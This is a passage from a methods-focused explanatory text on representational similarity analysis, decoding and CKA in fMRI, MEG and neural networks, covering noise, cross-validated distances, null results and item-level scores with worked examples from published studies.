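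RSA researchers already compute a statistic that can test directly whether the average patterns for a set of stimuli differ. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* (2020) recommends averaging the cross-validated Mahalanobis distances over all pairs of stimuli. This test needs no model RDM, so it can detect a difference even when a theory predicts the wrong relative distances.

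A direct test doesn't automatically replace a decoder tested on new items, because a few unusual stories could make the average patterns for pleasant and unpleasant stories differ. To guard against this, the researcher can compute the difference in two separate sets of stories, each with both kinds, and check whether the two differences point the same way.

### Which methods tell theories apart?

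Knowing that patterns differ doesn't establish which theory explains the differences. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte compared three ways to choose between theories. Encoding models predict each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the items' features and test the predictions on held-out data. Pattern component modelling calculates how probable the data would be if a theory's predicted **K**, the matrix of inner products between patterns, were correct. RSA compares the measured distances between patterns with the distances a theory predicts. All three methods depend on these inner products.

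The researchers simulated fMRI data with 160 voxels and eight scanning runs for three experiments. Two experiments used finger movements, five in one and 31 in the other. Their rival theories were that the patterns reflect muscle activity and that they reflect how often people move their fingers together in daily life. The third experiment used 96 images, and its rival theories were the seven layers of an image-recognition network. For every theory, the researchers generated 3,000 data sets and counted how often each method preferred the true theory to a rival, which guessing would do half the time.

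Pattern component modelling performed best, but it beat the best version of RSA by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points and encoding models by only 0.9 to 2 points. RSA and encoding models did not differ significantly. The lead may be even smaller on real data, because the simulated data met all of pattern component modelling's assumptions.

How researchers used each method mattered more. The best version of RSA accounted for the lower precision of large distances and for the noise shared by distances that involve the same pattern. For the 31 movements and the 96 images, it identified the correct theory about 10 percentage points more often than the next-best version. Rank correlation did much worse than the alternatives for the five movements, but relatively well in the other experiments. Rank correlation can miss differences between theories that predict nearly the same order of distances.

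Encoding models worked well only with a penalty on large weights. Without one, they performed no better than chance when a theory had one fewer feature than there were items. In the four-story system, for example, any three non-redundant features can reproduce all the differences between the patterns. Two theories with three features each would therefore fit equally well, even if completely different features were strong in each. With the penalty, a theory does better if its features are already in the right proportions.

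Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte argue that decoding is poorly suited to this kind of comparison, because a whole theory predicts how readable every feature is, while a decoder tests only the features the researcher chose. Filling an RDM with decoding accuracies would reduce graded differences to counts of right and wrong answers, and the group had found in earlier work that doing so lowered sensitivity.

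Wu and colleagues tested how well several measures separate families of vision models. RSA and linear CKA separated them by about 3.9 standard deviations. The gap was 3.59 for a measure that matches individual units, 2.96 for Procrustes alignment, which can rotate the patterns, and 2.09 for unrestricted linear regression. Two measures based on canonical correlations scored 1.55 and 1.02. Among the measures that fit one system's patterns to another's, those that allowed more freedom in the fit were worse at telling the families apart. The trend was similar when the group used fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs to distinguish visual areas of the brain.

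One explanation is that different families make much the same information linearly decodable but arrange it differently. Linear probes might show few differences between networks that RSA separates easily. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this is the reason or whether the more flexible measures are less precise.

### Null results in fMRI

All these methods sometimes produce null results. Saxe told her students that nobody can conclude anything from a null result in fMRI, which she called a "catastrophe" for the field. She reasoned that neurons with different preferences don't have to be separated at the scale of voxels.

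Saxe gave two examples of neurons that aren't grouped by what they respond to. Neurons in one face-responsive region of the monkey brain encode details such as the distance between the eyes. By her account, Doris Tsao and Winrich Freiwald found that a neuron's preferred detail doesn't predict its neighbours' preferences, and Tsao showed that fMRI can't detect this information. In the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, some neurons respond to good events and others to bad ones. Saxe said that work by Kay Tye shows these neurons to be as thoroughly mixed as their size allows.

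A rough calculation shows how little signal would remain in a voxel. Suppose that each of its 100,000 neurons prefers good or bad events at random. One group will typically outnumber the other by about √100,000, or 316 neurons, which is 0.3% of the total. With 500,000 neurons, the imbalance is 0.14%. It is smaller still if the two kinds alternate more evenly than chance. Noise would easily hide the signal that remains.

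The argument undermines many claims that different regions do different jobs, including some of Saxe's own, and she told the students they had no reason to believe her when she reported such differences. In one of her experiments, people read about a character who concludes from good or poor evidence, either seen or heard, that a sleeping potion has worked. Decoders could read the quality of the evidence from the right superior temporal sulcus, but not whether it was seen or heard. The left temporoparietal junction gave the opposite result. Both regions could still encode both features and differ only in which one is spread out coarsely enough for fMRI to detect.

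Failure to decode a feature from a region's voxel patterns can't show that the region lacks the feature. Decoding results can still show that the patterns differ between regions, if the researcher directly tests the difference in accuracy. Success in one region and failure in another isn't enough, because the accuracies might be 56% and 54%, just above and just below the threshold for significance.

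RSA uses the same voxels, so it can also miss features encoded by neurons that are finely mixed together. If a region encodes valence this way and blame in larger clusters, blame will dominate the measured distances, and a theory based on blame may fit better for that reason alone. So the spatial arrangement of neurons can also bias comparisons between theories that each fit the data better than chance.

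### When researchers can record every unit

Saxe's objection mostly doesn't apply to artificial networks, because researchers can read the exact activation of every unit. A similar problem can arise if they average a language model's activations over tokens. If a feature shifts the pattern one way at some tokens and the opposite way at others, the shifts may cancel out.

Complete recordings don't make null results conclusive, though. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme counterexample. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result that someone with the key could decrypt to get the correct intermediate answer. A researcher without the key could record every number in the machine and find no readable trace of the features it was using. There is no sign that ordinary training produces anything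 like this, and computing this way is too slow for many uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical constraints may push brains and networks towards simpler formats.

More often, a linear probe fails because the feature is present in a format the probe can't read, like the combined label in the four-story system. Different inputs usually produce at least slightly different activations, and no measurement noise hides the differences, so a layer seldom lacks all information about a feature of its input. A failed linear probe is therefore mainly evidence about the feature's format, and only at the layer and token the researcher chose.

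If a network's linear output layer computes a feature, as in the experiments with easy and hard questions, the feature must be linearly decodable from the preceding layer, so a linear probe there should succeed. If it fails, something is wrong with the probe or its training data.

### What makes a null result stronger

A positive control can help interpret a null result. The control is a feature that the researcher knows is present and tries to decode with the same data and procedure. If the control also fails, the null result is probably uninformative. If it succeeds, the data and the decoder are at least good enough for that feature. The control should be about as strong as the feature of interest, because a much easier feature may remain readable when the feature of interest does not. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, reducing the activations to two directions left the easy feature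 perfectly readable but hid the hard one. To test weaker signals, the researcher can add artificial ones of known size to the recorded patterns and find the smallest one the decoder detects.

In fMRI, a control feature may also be arranged more coarsely in the brain than the feature of interest. Decoding evidence quality from a region therefore doesn't show that a decoder would have found valence there if the region encoded it. Adding an artificial signal to the voxels can't show this either, but recording from single neurons can, at least for the neurons recorded.

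The researcher should also estimate the power of the test. Suppose a decoder has a true accuracy of 60%, about what Skerry and Saxe found for valence, and the test set has 40 independent items. The decoder must get at least 26 right for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Under the binomial distribution, it has a 32% chance of doing so, so the experiment would miss a real effect about two times out of three. With 200 test items, the chance of detecting the effect rises to about 86%.

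A confidence interval is more informative than a report that accuracy was not significantly above chance. If the decoder gets 20 of 40 items right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 35% to 65%. If it gets 100 of 200 right, the interval runs from roughly 43% to 57%. The larger experiment is evidence that this decoder, with this amount of training, reads the feature poorly if at all. In both cases, a decoder with more training data might do better.

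Trying a nonlinear decoder helps to separate the possible explanations. If it succeeds where a linear one fails, the patterns contain the information in a form that the linear decoder can't extract. If both fail despite plenty of data, it is more plausible that the patterns contain little information about the feature, although another decoder might still find it. But a nonlinear decoder needs more training data and may itself perform the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

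If RSA gives a low or negative correlation, researchers should check whether stronger features dominate the distances. They can do this by fitting several features together or by comparing items matched on the stronger features. The positive control should also be a weak feature here, because a strong one would dominate the distances and be easy to detect.

Intervening on activity is a stronger test of whether a network uses a feature, but researchers usually intervene on features that decoding, regression or a similar analysis has already found. If those analyses miss a feature, the interventions will probably miss it too. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can mask the effects of others, so that it seems to be the only one that matters. They recommend studying behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for whatever in the activations is needed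 to explain it. For example, if a network can correctly classify new lists by whether an odd number of inputs are on, it must be computing that somehow, even if the feature barely affects the distances between its activity patterns.

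## Noise and limited data

Analyses often miss a feature because the recordings are noisy and there are too few of them. Noise lowers the decoding accuracy of probing classifiers. In representational similarity analysis, it makes ordinary distances larger and can create structure in an RDM that the underlying patterns don't have.

### Single trials and averages

In the four-story system, with noise of standard deviation 2 in each unit, the best possible decoder has a single-trial accuracy of Φ(*d*/2*σ*), which is 84% for valence and 69% for intensity. More training data can't improve these figures, because this decoder already knows the true patterns. Its errors come from noise in the trial it classifies.

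Averaging *m* trials of the same story divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*m*. Averaging four trials reduces it from 2 to 1 and raises accuracy on the averages to 98% for valence and 84% for intensity. Comparisons between average patterns therefore keep improving as an experiment collects more trials, while single-trial accuracy levels off. With 64 trials per story, the noise in each average has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the two-step difference between intense and mild stories is clear, but a decoder would still get the intensity wrong on about three single trials in ten.

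Researchers can also average trials before decoding. In *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG*, Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy (2018) averaged the 20 to 30 trials per picture in each session into five patterns. Averaging adds no information because it only replaces many noisy examples with a few cleaner ones. A study that reports 84% accuracy for averages of four trials may therefore have found the same neural code as one that reports 69% for single trials.

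### How noise inflates distances

If each reading has noise with variance *σ*², the noise adds an average of 2*σ*² per unit to the squared distance between two readings, whatever the true difference. In the example, which has two units, the noise adds 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 for single trials and 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for averages of four trials.

| Stories differ in | True squared distance | Expected, averages of four | Expected, single trials |
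|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same story, read twice) | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Intensity only | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Valence only | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| Both | 20 | 24 | 36 |

Adding the same amount to every distance preserves their order and the differences between them. If the noise is equal for all items, the inflation therefore doesn't affect a Pearson or rank correlation with a model RDM, although random scatter around the expected values still lowers the fit. The inflation does distort ratios between distances. The largest true distance between two stories is five times the smallest, but with single trials it appears only 1.8 times as large. A distance above zero is also no longer evidence that two patterns differ.

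Unequal noise is worse because it can create differences between distances that are truly equal. Suppose a system responds identically to all four stories, so every true distance is 0. The researcher averages four trials for three of the stories but has only one usable trial for the story about the swimmer, because people kept moving in the scanner. Noise now adds 2 × (4 + 1) = 10 to each distance that involves the swimmer and 4 to each of the others. The swimmer is the only character in danger, so a model RDM for danger would fit the expected distances perfectly. Schütt and colleagues warn that ordinary distances can reflect the structure of the experiment in this way, both when some conditions are noisier than others and when the noise in some pairs of conditions is correlated. Using equal numbers of trials would solve the problem in this example but would require discarding data.

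### Cross-validated distances

A better remedy is to estimate the difference between two patterns twice, from independent parts of the data A and B, and multiply the two estimates:

*d̂*² = (**x**ᴬ − **y**ᴬ)·(**x**ᴮ − **y**ᴮ).

Each estimate is the true difference **δ** plus some noise, **ε**ᴬ or **ε**ᴮ, so the product is

**δ**·**δ** + **δ**·**ε**ᴮ + **ε**ᴬ·**δ** + **ε**ᴬ·**ε**ᴮ.

The first term is the true squared distance. The others average to zero because the noise in one part is unrelated to the noise in the other. An ordinary squared distance multiplies one noisy difference by itself, which produces the term **ε**·**ε**, a sum of squares that can only be positive. Walther's workshop slides, *Estimating representational dissimilarity measures*, go through this expansion line by line.

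The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. The true difference between the mild and intense negative stories is (0, 2), with a squared length of 4. If noise turns it into (3, 1) in part A and (−1, 2) in part B, the cross-validated estimate is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. Researchers have to keep negative estimates, even though a true squared distance can't be negative, because they balance the estimates that are too high. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out that when the true distance is 0, the estimates scatter symmetrically around 0. A researcher can therefore test whether two patterns differ, or whether one distance is twice another.

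With four scanning runs, one can multiply the difference from each run by the average difference from the other three, or split the runs into halves in all three possible ways. Walther shows that both methods give the same result, the average product over all six pairs of runs.

Cross-validation makes the distance estimates slightly less precise. In the example with four trials per story, the squared distance between stories that differ only in intensity has a standard deviation of 7.3 with cross-validation and 6.9 without it. But the benefit was clear in the MEG data of Guggenmos and colleagues. The ordinary Euclidean distance stayed high long after a picture appeared, even as decoding accuracy fell, while the cross-validated distance fell along with the accuracy.

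### Decoding accuracy as a distance

An RDM made of decoding accuracies also has a meaningful zero point, since accuracy for identical patterns is 50% on average. But *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther et al., 2016) found that continuous distances were substantially more reliable than decoding accuracies in simulations and four fMRI data sets, meaning that RDMs from different parts of the data resembled each other more closely.

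Their two reasons are that accuracy reduces each graded score to right or wrong, and that a decision boundary is vulnerable to shifts of all the patterns between runs. For example, suppose a change in the scanner adds 3 to unit 1 throughout the test run. The negative stories move from −2 to 1 and the positive ones from 2 to 5, so a decoder with its boundary at 0 classifies all of them as positive and its accuracy drops to 50%. The difference between the patterns is still 4, so a distance computed from differences within each run is unaffected.

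Accuracy also becomes less informative near its ceiling. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, decoders could tell fingers apart almost perfectly, so accuracy could show little about which fingers had the most similar patterns. The researchers therefore added cross-validated distances, which multiply the differences between patterns from separate scanning sessions so that only the part that was stable over time counts.

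Guggenmos and colleagues tested whether using the decoder's decision values could make up for the lost detail. They multiplied the +½ for each correct answer and the −½ for each error by the decision value, so that confident answers counted for more. Sixteen people had seen the same 92 pictures in two MEG sessions, so the group could correlate each person's RDMs from the two sessions. They tried several decoders, including linear discriminant analysis, a support vector machine and WeiRD, which Guggenmos had helped develop. WeiRD assigns a pattern to the class with the nearer average and gives more weight to informative sensors.

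The table shows how much the correlation between sessions differed from that of the cross-validated Euclidean distance. Some figures combine two of the group's comparisons.

| Measure | Difference in reliability |
|---|---|
| Correlation distance, not cross-validated | +0.062 |
| WeiRD, weighted by decision values | +0.025 |
| Euclidean distance, not cross-validated | +0.005 |
| Linear discriminant analysis, weighted by decision values | −0.047 |
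| Support vector machine, weighted by decision values | −0.063 |

Unweighted accuracies were generally less reliable than distances. Weighting made most of the decoders more reliable, bringing two of them close to the distances and making WeiRD more reliable than the distances. But when reliability also required the two RDMs to match in their average and scale, unweighted accuracies were generally more reliable than distances, and weighting made most decoders less reliable, probably because decision values can be extreme.

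The correlation distance's lead in repeatability is misleading. Every picture evoked a large common response, so the patterns for different pictures became more alike by this measure after the pictures appeared. The common response recurs in every session, which makes the RDM repeatable, but it carries no information about how the pictures differ. The lead disappeared once the group subtracted the average pattern. The group recommends the cross-validated Euclidean distance as the default.

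### Does noise normalisation help?

All the figures in that table come from data that Guggenmos and colleagues had first rescaled with the noise covariance matrix, which turns a Euclidean distance into a Mahalanobis distance. This noise normalisation raised reliability by 0.07 on average and decoding accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points, and it usually mattered more than the choice of measure. Walther and colleagues had also found that it improved every measure they tried on fMRI data.

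Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, repeated the test on three other fMRI data sets, with four measures of distance. The results were inconsistent:

| Stimuli and brain region | People | Runs | Effect on reliability within each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 striped patterns, primary visual cortex | 10 | 12 | Better for all four measures |
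| 54 pictures of objects, object-selective visual cortex | 14 | 16 (one person 14) | Better only for the cross-validated Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances |
| 75 videos of people touching people or objects, temporoparietal junction | 21 | 6 | Worse overall |

For the videos, normalisation also lowered both the agreement between people and the fit of the model RDM. The small number of runs doesn't seem to explain this, because normalisation still helped with the striped patterns when the group used only six runs. The effect does depend on the brain region. In the visual areas of people who watched the videos, normalisation made little difference to reliability within each person, and in a parietal area of those who saw the objects, it tended to do harm.

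Walther and colleagues reported a consistent benefit, but only in simulations and four data sets, and these results suggest that it doesn't extend to every experiment. The way the noise is estimated also matters, since the RDMs became less reliable when Guggenmos and colleagues estimated it only from the moments before each picture appeared. Dividing each voxel's response by its own noise level is a more cautious option. It helped less than the full matrix where the full matrix helped, but had no significant effect on the videos. Ritchie and colleagues advise against adding steps to an analysis without good reason. A researcher who tries several versions should at least choose between them by reliability, not by how well a favoured theory fits.

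### Structure from the order of events

Cross-validation works only if the noise in the two parts of the data is independent, and patterns from the same scanning run often violate this condition. The blood response peaks about six seconds after the neural activity, so responses to successive events overlap and researchers have to use regression to separate them. If the regression assigns too much signal to one event, it tends to assign too little to the next. The errors in the two patterns are then correlated, and the correlation depends on which events tend to follow each other.

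In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged faces and houses in a task with 16 states, some of which often followed certain others. Patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the bottom of the frontal lobes, seemed to fall into three groups that matched the structure of the task. When the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers and ran the same analysis, the result looked almost the same. On average, the similarities between states in the random data explained 84% of the variance in those from the real data.

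If **D** is the matrix that describes when each event happened and what response to expect, the regression estimates the patterns as

**B̂** = **B** + (**D**ᵀ**D**)⁻¹**D**ᵀ**E**,

where **B** contains the true patterns and **E** the noise in the scanner signal. Even if that noise is completely random from one moment to the next, with variance *σ*², the errors in the estimated patterns have the covariance *σ*²(**D**ᵀ**D**)⁻¹. This depends on the timetable of the experiment and not on what the brain region encodes. Skipping the regression doesn't avoid the problem. When Cai and colleagues applied the timetable to scans of resting people and compared the raw patterns, they again found spurious structure.

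Comparing patterns only across runs greatly reduces the bias, but some studies need comparisons within a run. A Bayesian version of RSA proposed for these studies estimates the similarities directly from the scanner signal, without first estimating the patterns. Some bias remains when the signal is very weak. Before collecting data, researchers can do a simple check for bias by running the planned analysis on random numbers.

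### New people and new items

Even with perfect measurements, a result might not hold for other people and other items, so Schütt and colleagues resample both. The obvious way to do this is a two-factor bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing people and items at random from those in the study, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the results vary.

However, Schütt and colleagues found that this procedure counts measurement noise three times. Let *P* be the variance due to the choice of people, *I* the variance due to the choice of items, and *N* the variance due to noise. The correct total is *P* + *I* + *N*. Resampling people alone gives *P* + *N*, because the noise varies from person to person as well. Resampling items alone gives *I* + *N*, and resampling both gives *P* + *I* + 3*N*. The correct total follows from combining the three results:

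2 × [(*P* + *N*) + (*I* + *N*)] − (*P* + *I* + 3*N*) = *P* + *I* + *N*.

If all three sources are equally large, the uncorrected method overstates the variance by two thirds. Using it rarely leads to the false conclusion that one model is better than another, but it misses many real differences between models. The correction recovers much of the lost sensitivity while keeping the rate of these false conclusions below 5% in the group's simulations.

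### Recording only some of the units

Neuroscientists usually record a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region, but this may be enough to estimate representational distances. A squared distance is a sum over neurons, so a random sample of neurons can estimate it, much as a survey of 500 people can estimate the average height in a country. In simulations from *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* (Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, 2024), about 50 randomly chosen neurons gave an RDM that correlated highly with the true one.

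Voxels are different because each one adds up the activity of many neurons. If every voxel weights the neurons at random with weights *w*, the expected squared distance per voxel is

Var(*w*) × ‖**x** − **y**‖² + E(*w*)² × (Σ*x*ᵢ − Σ*y*ᵢ)²,

where **x** and **y** are the neurons' patterns, and Var(*w*) and E(*w*) are the variance and average of the weights. The second term exaggerates differences in total activity. Suppose that the two units of the four-story system are neurons and that the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The runner and the lonely man have a true squared distance of 20, as do the swimmer and the woman on the bench. But the total activity differs by 6 in the first pair and by 2 in the second, so the voxels give distances of 10.7 and 2.7.

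Subtracting each pattern's average over voxels removes the distortion, because it is equivalent to shifting each neuron's weights to average zero across voxels, which makes the second term zero. This may explain why the correlation distance, which includes the subtraction, has worked well in fMRI. But the correlation distance also divides by the spread of each pattern, which made the estimates worse in the simulations. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte therefore suggest subtracting the average and then using a Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance. Their result assumes that voxels sample neurons independently of what the neurons respond to. Real voxels pool neighbouring neurons, which often respond alike, so features arranged in coarse clusters will still dominate.

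Few units cause a different problem for CKA. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied the standard estimator, which already corrects for the limited number of items. When researchers sample *Q*₁ units from one system and *Q*₂ from the other, the average score is approximately

true CKA / √[(1 + (*γ*₁ − 1)/*Q*₁)(1 + (*γ*₂ − 1)/*Q*₂)].

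Here *γ* is the effective number of dimensions that a system's patterns occupy. It equals (Σ*λ*ᵢ)²/Σ*λ*ᵢ², where *λ*ᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th main axis of the cloud of points. For the four stories, with variances of 4 and 1, *γ* is 25/17, or about 1.5. If two identical systems have a *γ* of 51 and the researcher records 50 units from each, the expected score is about 0.5 instead of 1.

The group proposed a corrected estimator and tested it on recordings from two monkeys. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal should have a true score of 1 on average. The usual estimators gave much lower values, while the new one came close to 1 even with few electrodes. When the group compared the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for the primary visual cortex, 0.45 for area V4 and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex. A network that scores lower on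 the inferior temporal cortex than on the primary visual cortex may therefore model both regions equally well, because the monkeys also match each other less well in the inferior temporal cortex.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no correction can make the estimated score right on average for all systems. They show that the squared distance between the two centred **K** matrices, with each matrix divided by its number of units, does have an unbiased estimator. This distance is equivalent to a form of RSA and, unlike CKA, changes if one system's activity is stronger overall. They do not recommend any single measure.

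The variance of their estimate is at most proportional to *D*²*e* + *e*², where *D* is the true distance and

*e* = 1/items + 1/units in system 1 + 1/units in system 2.

This rate doesn't depend on the complexity of the stimuli. With 100 items and 100 units from each system, *e* is 0.03. Using 10,000 items would lower it only to 0.02, while tripling both the items and the units from each system would lower it to 0.01. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend roughly equal numbers of items and units. They also show that one presentation per item is enough for an unbiased estimate if the noise is independent across neurons, and two are enough if it is correlated. The remaining time is better spent on new items than on more repeats.

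These results assume random sampling. Neurons with similar preferences are often close together, so electrodes in one spot may record too many neurons of one type. *Contravariance Theory* notes that repeated measurements remove trial noise but can't recover units or stimuli that nobody sampled. If the sampling stays biased, more data will make the estimate of the geometry more precise without correcting its error.

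### What replaces noise in artificial networks

Running the same prompt through a language model again normally gives the same activations, so repeats add no information. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. If a researcher is studying valence, differences in topic, length and anything else that varies among prompts with the same valence label act much like noise.

This variation also inflates distances, especially in large layers. Suppose that a layer has 4,096 units, each with a variance of 1 among prompts with the same label, and that the true squared distance between the average positive and negative patterns is 16. With 50 prompts per label, the expected squared distance between the measured averages is 16 + 4,096 × (1/50 + 1/50), or about 180. A cross-validated squared distance, computed from two separate sets of prompts, would be 16 on average.

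CKA can fail even more badly when there are more units than items. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared random matrices that had nothing to do with each other. For large samples, the uncorrected score is

1/√[(1 + *P*/*Q*₁)(1 + *P*/*Q*₂)],

where *P* is the number of items and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the numbers of units. With 100 prompts and 1,000 units in each layer, two unrelated layers would score 0.91. In a space with so many dimensions, random patterns are all nearly the same distance apart, so the two **K** matrices look alike. Their largest entries are on the diagonal, where each pattern is multiplied by itself. The standard correction leaves these entries out and gives a score near 0 for random data.

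Researchers can check a similarity score by shuffling the items and computing the score again. Shuffling pairs each pattern in one system with the pattern for a random item in the other, which destroys any real correspondence. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which used 25,000 items, the corrected CKA of shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the scores of shuffled pairs to calibrate the real score. The calibrated scores closely matched those from the standard correction for CKA, and the method also works for measures that have no such correction.

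Neither more prompts nor any of these corrections will help if the wording varies with the feature. Suppose most of the stories about bad events contain negations, such as a letter that never came or a friend who did not call. A layer that encodes only negation will then separate the stories about good events from those about bad ones in every subset of the prompts. Cross-validation will confirm the difference because it is real, and shuffling the labels will show that it is not due to chance. To separate negation from whether the event is good or bad, the researcher needs stories of both kinds with and without negations.

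## Results for single items

Most ways of reducing noise involve averaging over trials, people or stories. An average can show that a region's patterns differ between good and bad events, but researchers may also want to know how the region responded to one story, or which of a thousand prompts contain a feature. Decoders give a result for each item, though often an unreliable one, while RSA normally gives one result for the whole set.

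### Labels, decision values and proportions

The sign of a linear decoder's decision value, **w**·**x** + *b*, gives an item's predicted label. Dividing the decision value by the length of **w** gives the pattern's distance from the decision boundary. This step matters when comparing decoders, because doubling **w** and *b* doubles every decision value without changing any label. Distances also depend on how strongly each person's voxels respond, so researchers who combine results across people often score an item by the proportion of people whose patterns the decoder assigned to a given class.

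This proportion can vary by degree even though each label is a yes or no. Suppose the four-story system also responds to a fifth story, about a man who just misses his bus. Missing a bus is only slightly bad, so the story's pattern lies at −0.5 on the valence axis, while the pattern for the lonely man's story lies at −2. With noise of standard deviation 2 and a boundary at 0, the decoder labels the bus story negative on 60% of single trials and the lonely man's story negative on 84%.

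With one trial from each of 17 people, the expected gap of 24 percentage points is only 1.6 times its standard error. Comparing average decision values instead would raise this ratio to 2.2, if everyone's values were on the same scale.

People also tend to sort a picture as animate or inanimate faster when its pattern lies farther from a decoder's boundary between the two. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) take such a correlation as evidence that the information is in a format suitable for guiding behaviour, but say that it does not imply a causal link. An easily seen picture could produce both a clear pattern in one region and a quick response based on another region. *Using neural distance to predict reaction time* also points out that earlier experiments of this kind had not controlled for visual properties such as shape.

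### How good was the evidence?

The experiment with good and poor evidence from Saxe's lecture shows what item scores can add. For *Mentalizing regions represent distributed, continuous, and abstract dimensions of others' beliefs*, Koster-Hale, Richardson and colleagues (2017) scanned 20 people and analysed data from 17, excluding two who had moved too much and one who did not finish.

Each person listened to 40 stories in which a character comes to believe something. Every story had four versions, and each person heard only one. In one story, a woman concludes that there is a wolf outside because, depending on the version, she sees large, fresh paw prints in good light, sees some old markings in dim light, hears a growl, or hears about the prints from a friend. Half of the stories ended happily and half sadly, and the listeners' only task was to say which.

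The group trained support vector machines on the responses to the part of each story that described the evidence, using up to 100 voxels per region. They trained on four scanning runs and tested on the fifth, so the test stories were always new. The main results were as follows, with *p*-values from tests of whether accuracy was above 50%:

| Distinction | Region | Accuracy | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
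| Strong or weak visual evidence | Right temporoparietal junction | 56% | 0.014 |
| Strong or weak visual evidence | Right superior temporal sulcus | 58% | 0.023 |
| Seen or heard | Left temporoparietal junction | 59% | 0.007 |
| Seen or heard | Right temporoparietal junction | 55% | 0.027 |
| Happy or sad ending | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 57% | 0.038 |

No region distinguished hearing the evidence directly from hearing about it. The group had predicted that both temporoparietal junctions would encode the strength of the evidence and whether it was seen or heard. After correction for two regions, which set the threshold at *p* < 0.025, the result for strength was significant in the right junction and the result for seen or heard was significant in the left. The result for happy and sad endings did not meet its corrected threshold of 0.017.

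Koster-Hale and colleagues then calculated the proportion of times the decoder classed each version of a story as containing strong evidence. Other people had rated the evidence online on a scale from 1 to 7. For the 80 versions with visual evidence, these ratings correlated with the proportions from the right temporoparietal junction (*r* = 0.29, *p* = 0.009). The correlation could have arisen merely because the strong versions had higher ratings and the decoder could tell strong from weak. But the ratings still predicted the proportions in a regression that included the strong or weak labels (*p* = 0.038), so they contained information about the stories beyond the labels.

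Item scores can also show what else a decoder might be using. In the left temporoparietal junction, the decoder classed a story as "seen" more often when its words were more concrete (*r* = 0.18). Descriptions of things seen were more concrete overall, so the researchers suggest that the decoder was partly using concreteness. The right junction showed no such relation.

### The replication and the small effects

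Koster-Hale and colleagues tested whether the result for strength of evidence replicated by reanalysing an earlier experiment with 20 other people, who read stories and judged how much blame a character deserved. In one story, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee, believing that it is sugar. The container is either labelled "sugar" or has no label. Decoders distinguished justified from unjustified beliefs with 54% accuracy in the right temporoparietal junction (*p* < 0.05). In the right superior temporal sulcus, accuracy was 47%, significantly lower than in the first experiment.

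The group acknowledges that the first result in the sulcus may have been spurious. They found it by searching 21 regions outside the two they had predicted, and with a 5% threshold about one of 21 regions would pass by chance. They had also suggested that the sulcus and the junction encode different aspects of justification, partly because the two regions' item scores were not significantly correlated. But noisy scores would correlate weakly even if both regions encoded the same thing.

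At 56% accuracy, the decoder got about 11 of each person's 20 visual stories right, when guessing would get 10. By the measure of information that Pohl and colleagues use, a label that is right this often removes only about 1% of the uncertainty about a story, so it would be useless for finding out what one person made of one story. Together, the two experiments, which used different people, stories and tasks, give reasonable support to the more modest claim that patterns in the right temporoparietal junction carry some information about the strength of another person's evidence. The support is not overwhelming, because the second result only just reached significance.

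The correlation of 0.29 is hard to interpret because only about four of the 17 people heard each version of a story. A proportion based on four labels has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points from chance alone. If the true probabilities varied between versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, even a perfect predictor of them would reach a correlation of only about 0.39. The observed value is therefore compatible with a close relation between the ratings and the patterns, but also with a weak one, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.48. The second experiment tested only accuracy, so only the first provides evidence for the relation to ratings.

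Koster-Hale and colleagues conclude that the region represents justification as a continuous feature. In her lecture, Saxe suggested imagining a group of neurons that respond more strongly to better evidence. But the proportion of "strong" labels across people could rise with the ratings even if each listener's brain registered the evidence only as good or bad. Clear paw prints would convince nearly everyone, while moderately clear ones would convince only some listeners. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to look within individual people, for example at whether moderately good evidence produces intermediate decision values or a mixture of high and low ones.

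### One row of the RDM

Classic RSA gives one number per model, which Saxe called "an all things considered answer". But each row of an RDM lists one item's distances from all the others, so a researcher can look up that item's nearest neighbours or correlate the row with the same row of a model RDM.

In the original four-story system, each row has a correlation of 0.97 with the valence model, the same as the whole matrix. Now suppose that the story about the man eating alone strikes people as peaceful, and that its pattern moves from (−2, −1) to (1, −1), close to the positive stories. The correlation for the whole matrix falls to 0.14. The rows show where the trouble is:

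| Story | Distances from the other three, in the original order | Valence model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer dragged out to sea | 13, 16, 20 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.82 |
| Man eating alone | 13, 5, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | −0.94 |
| Runner winning a race | 16, 5, 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.56 |
| Woman on the bench | 20, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.37 |

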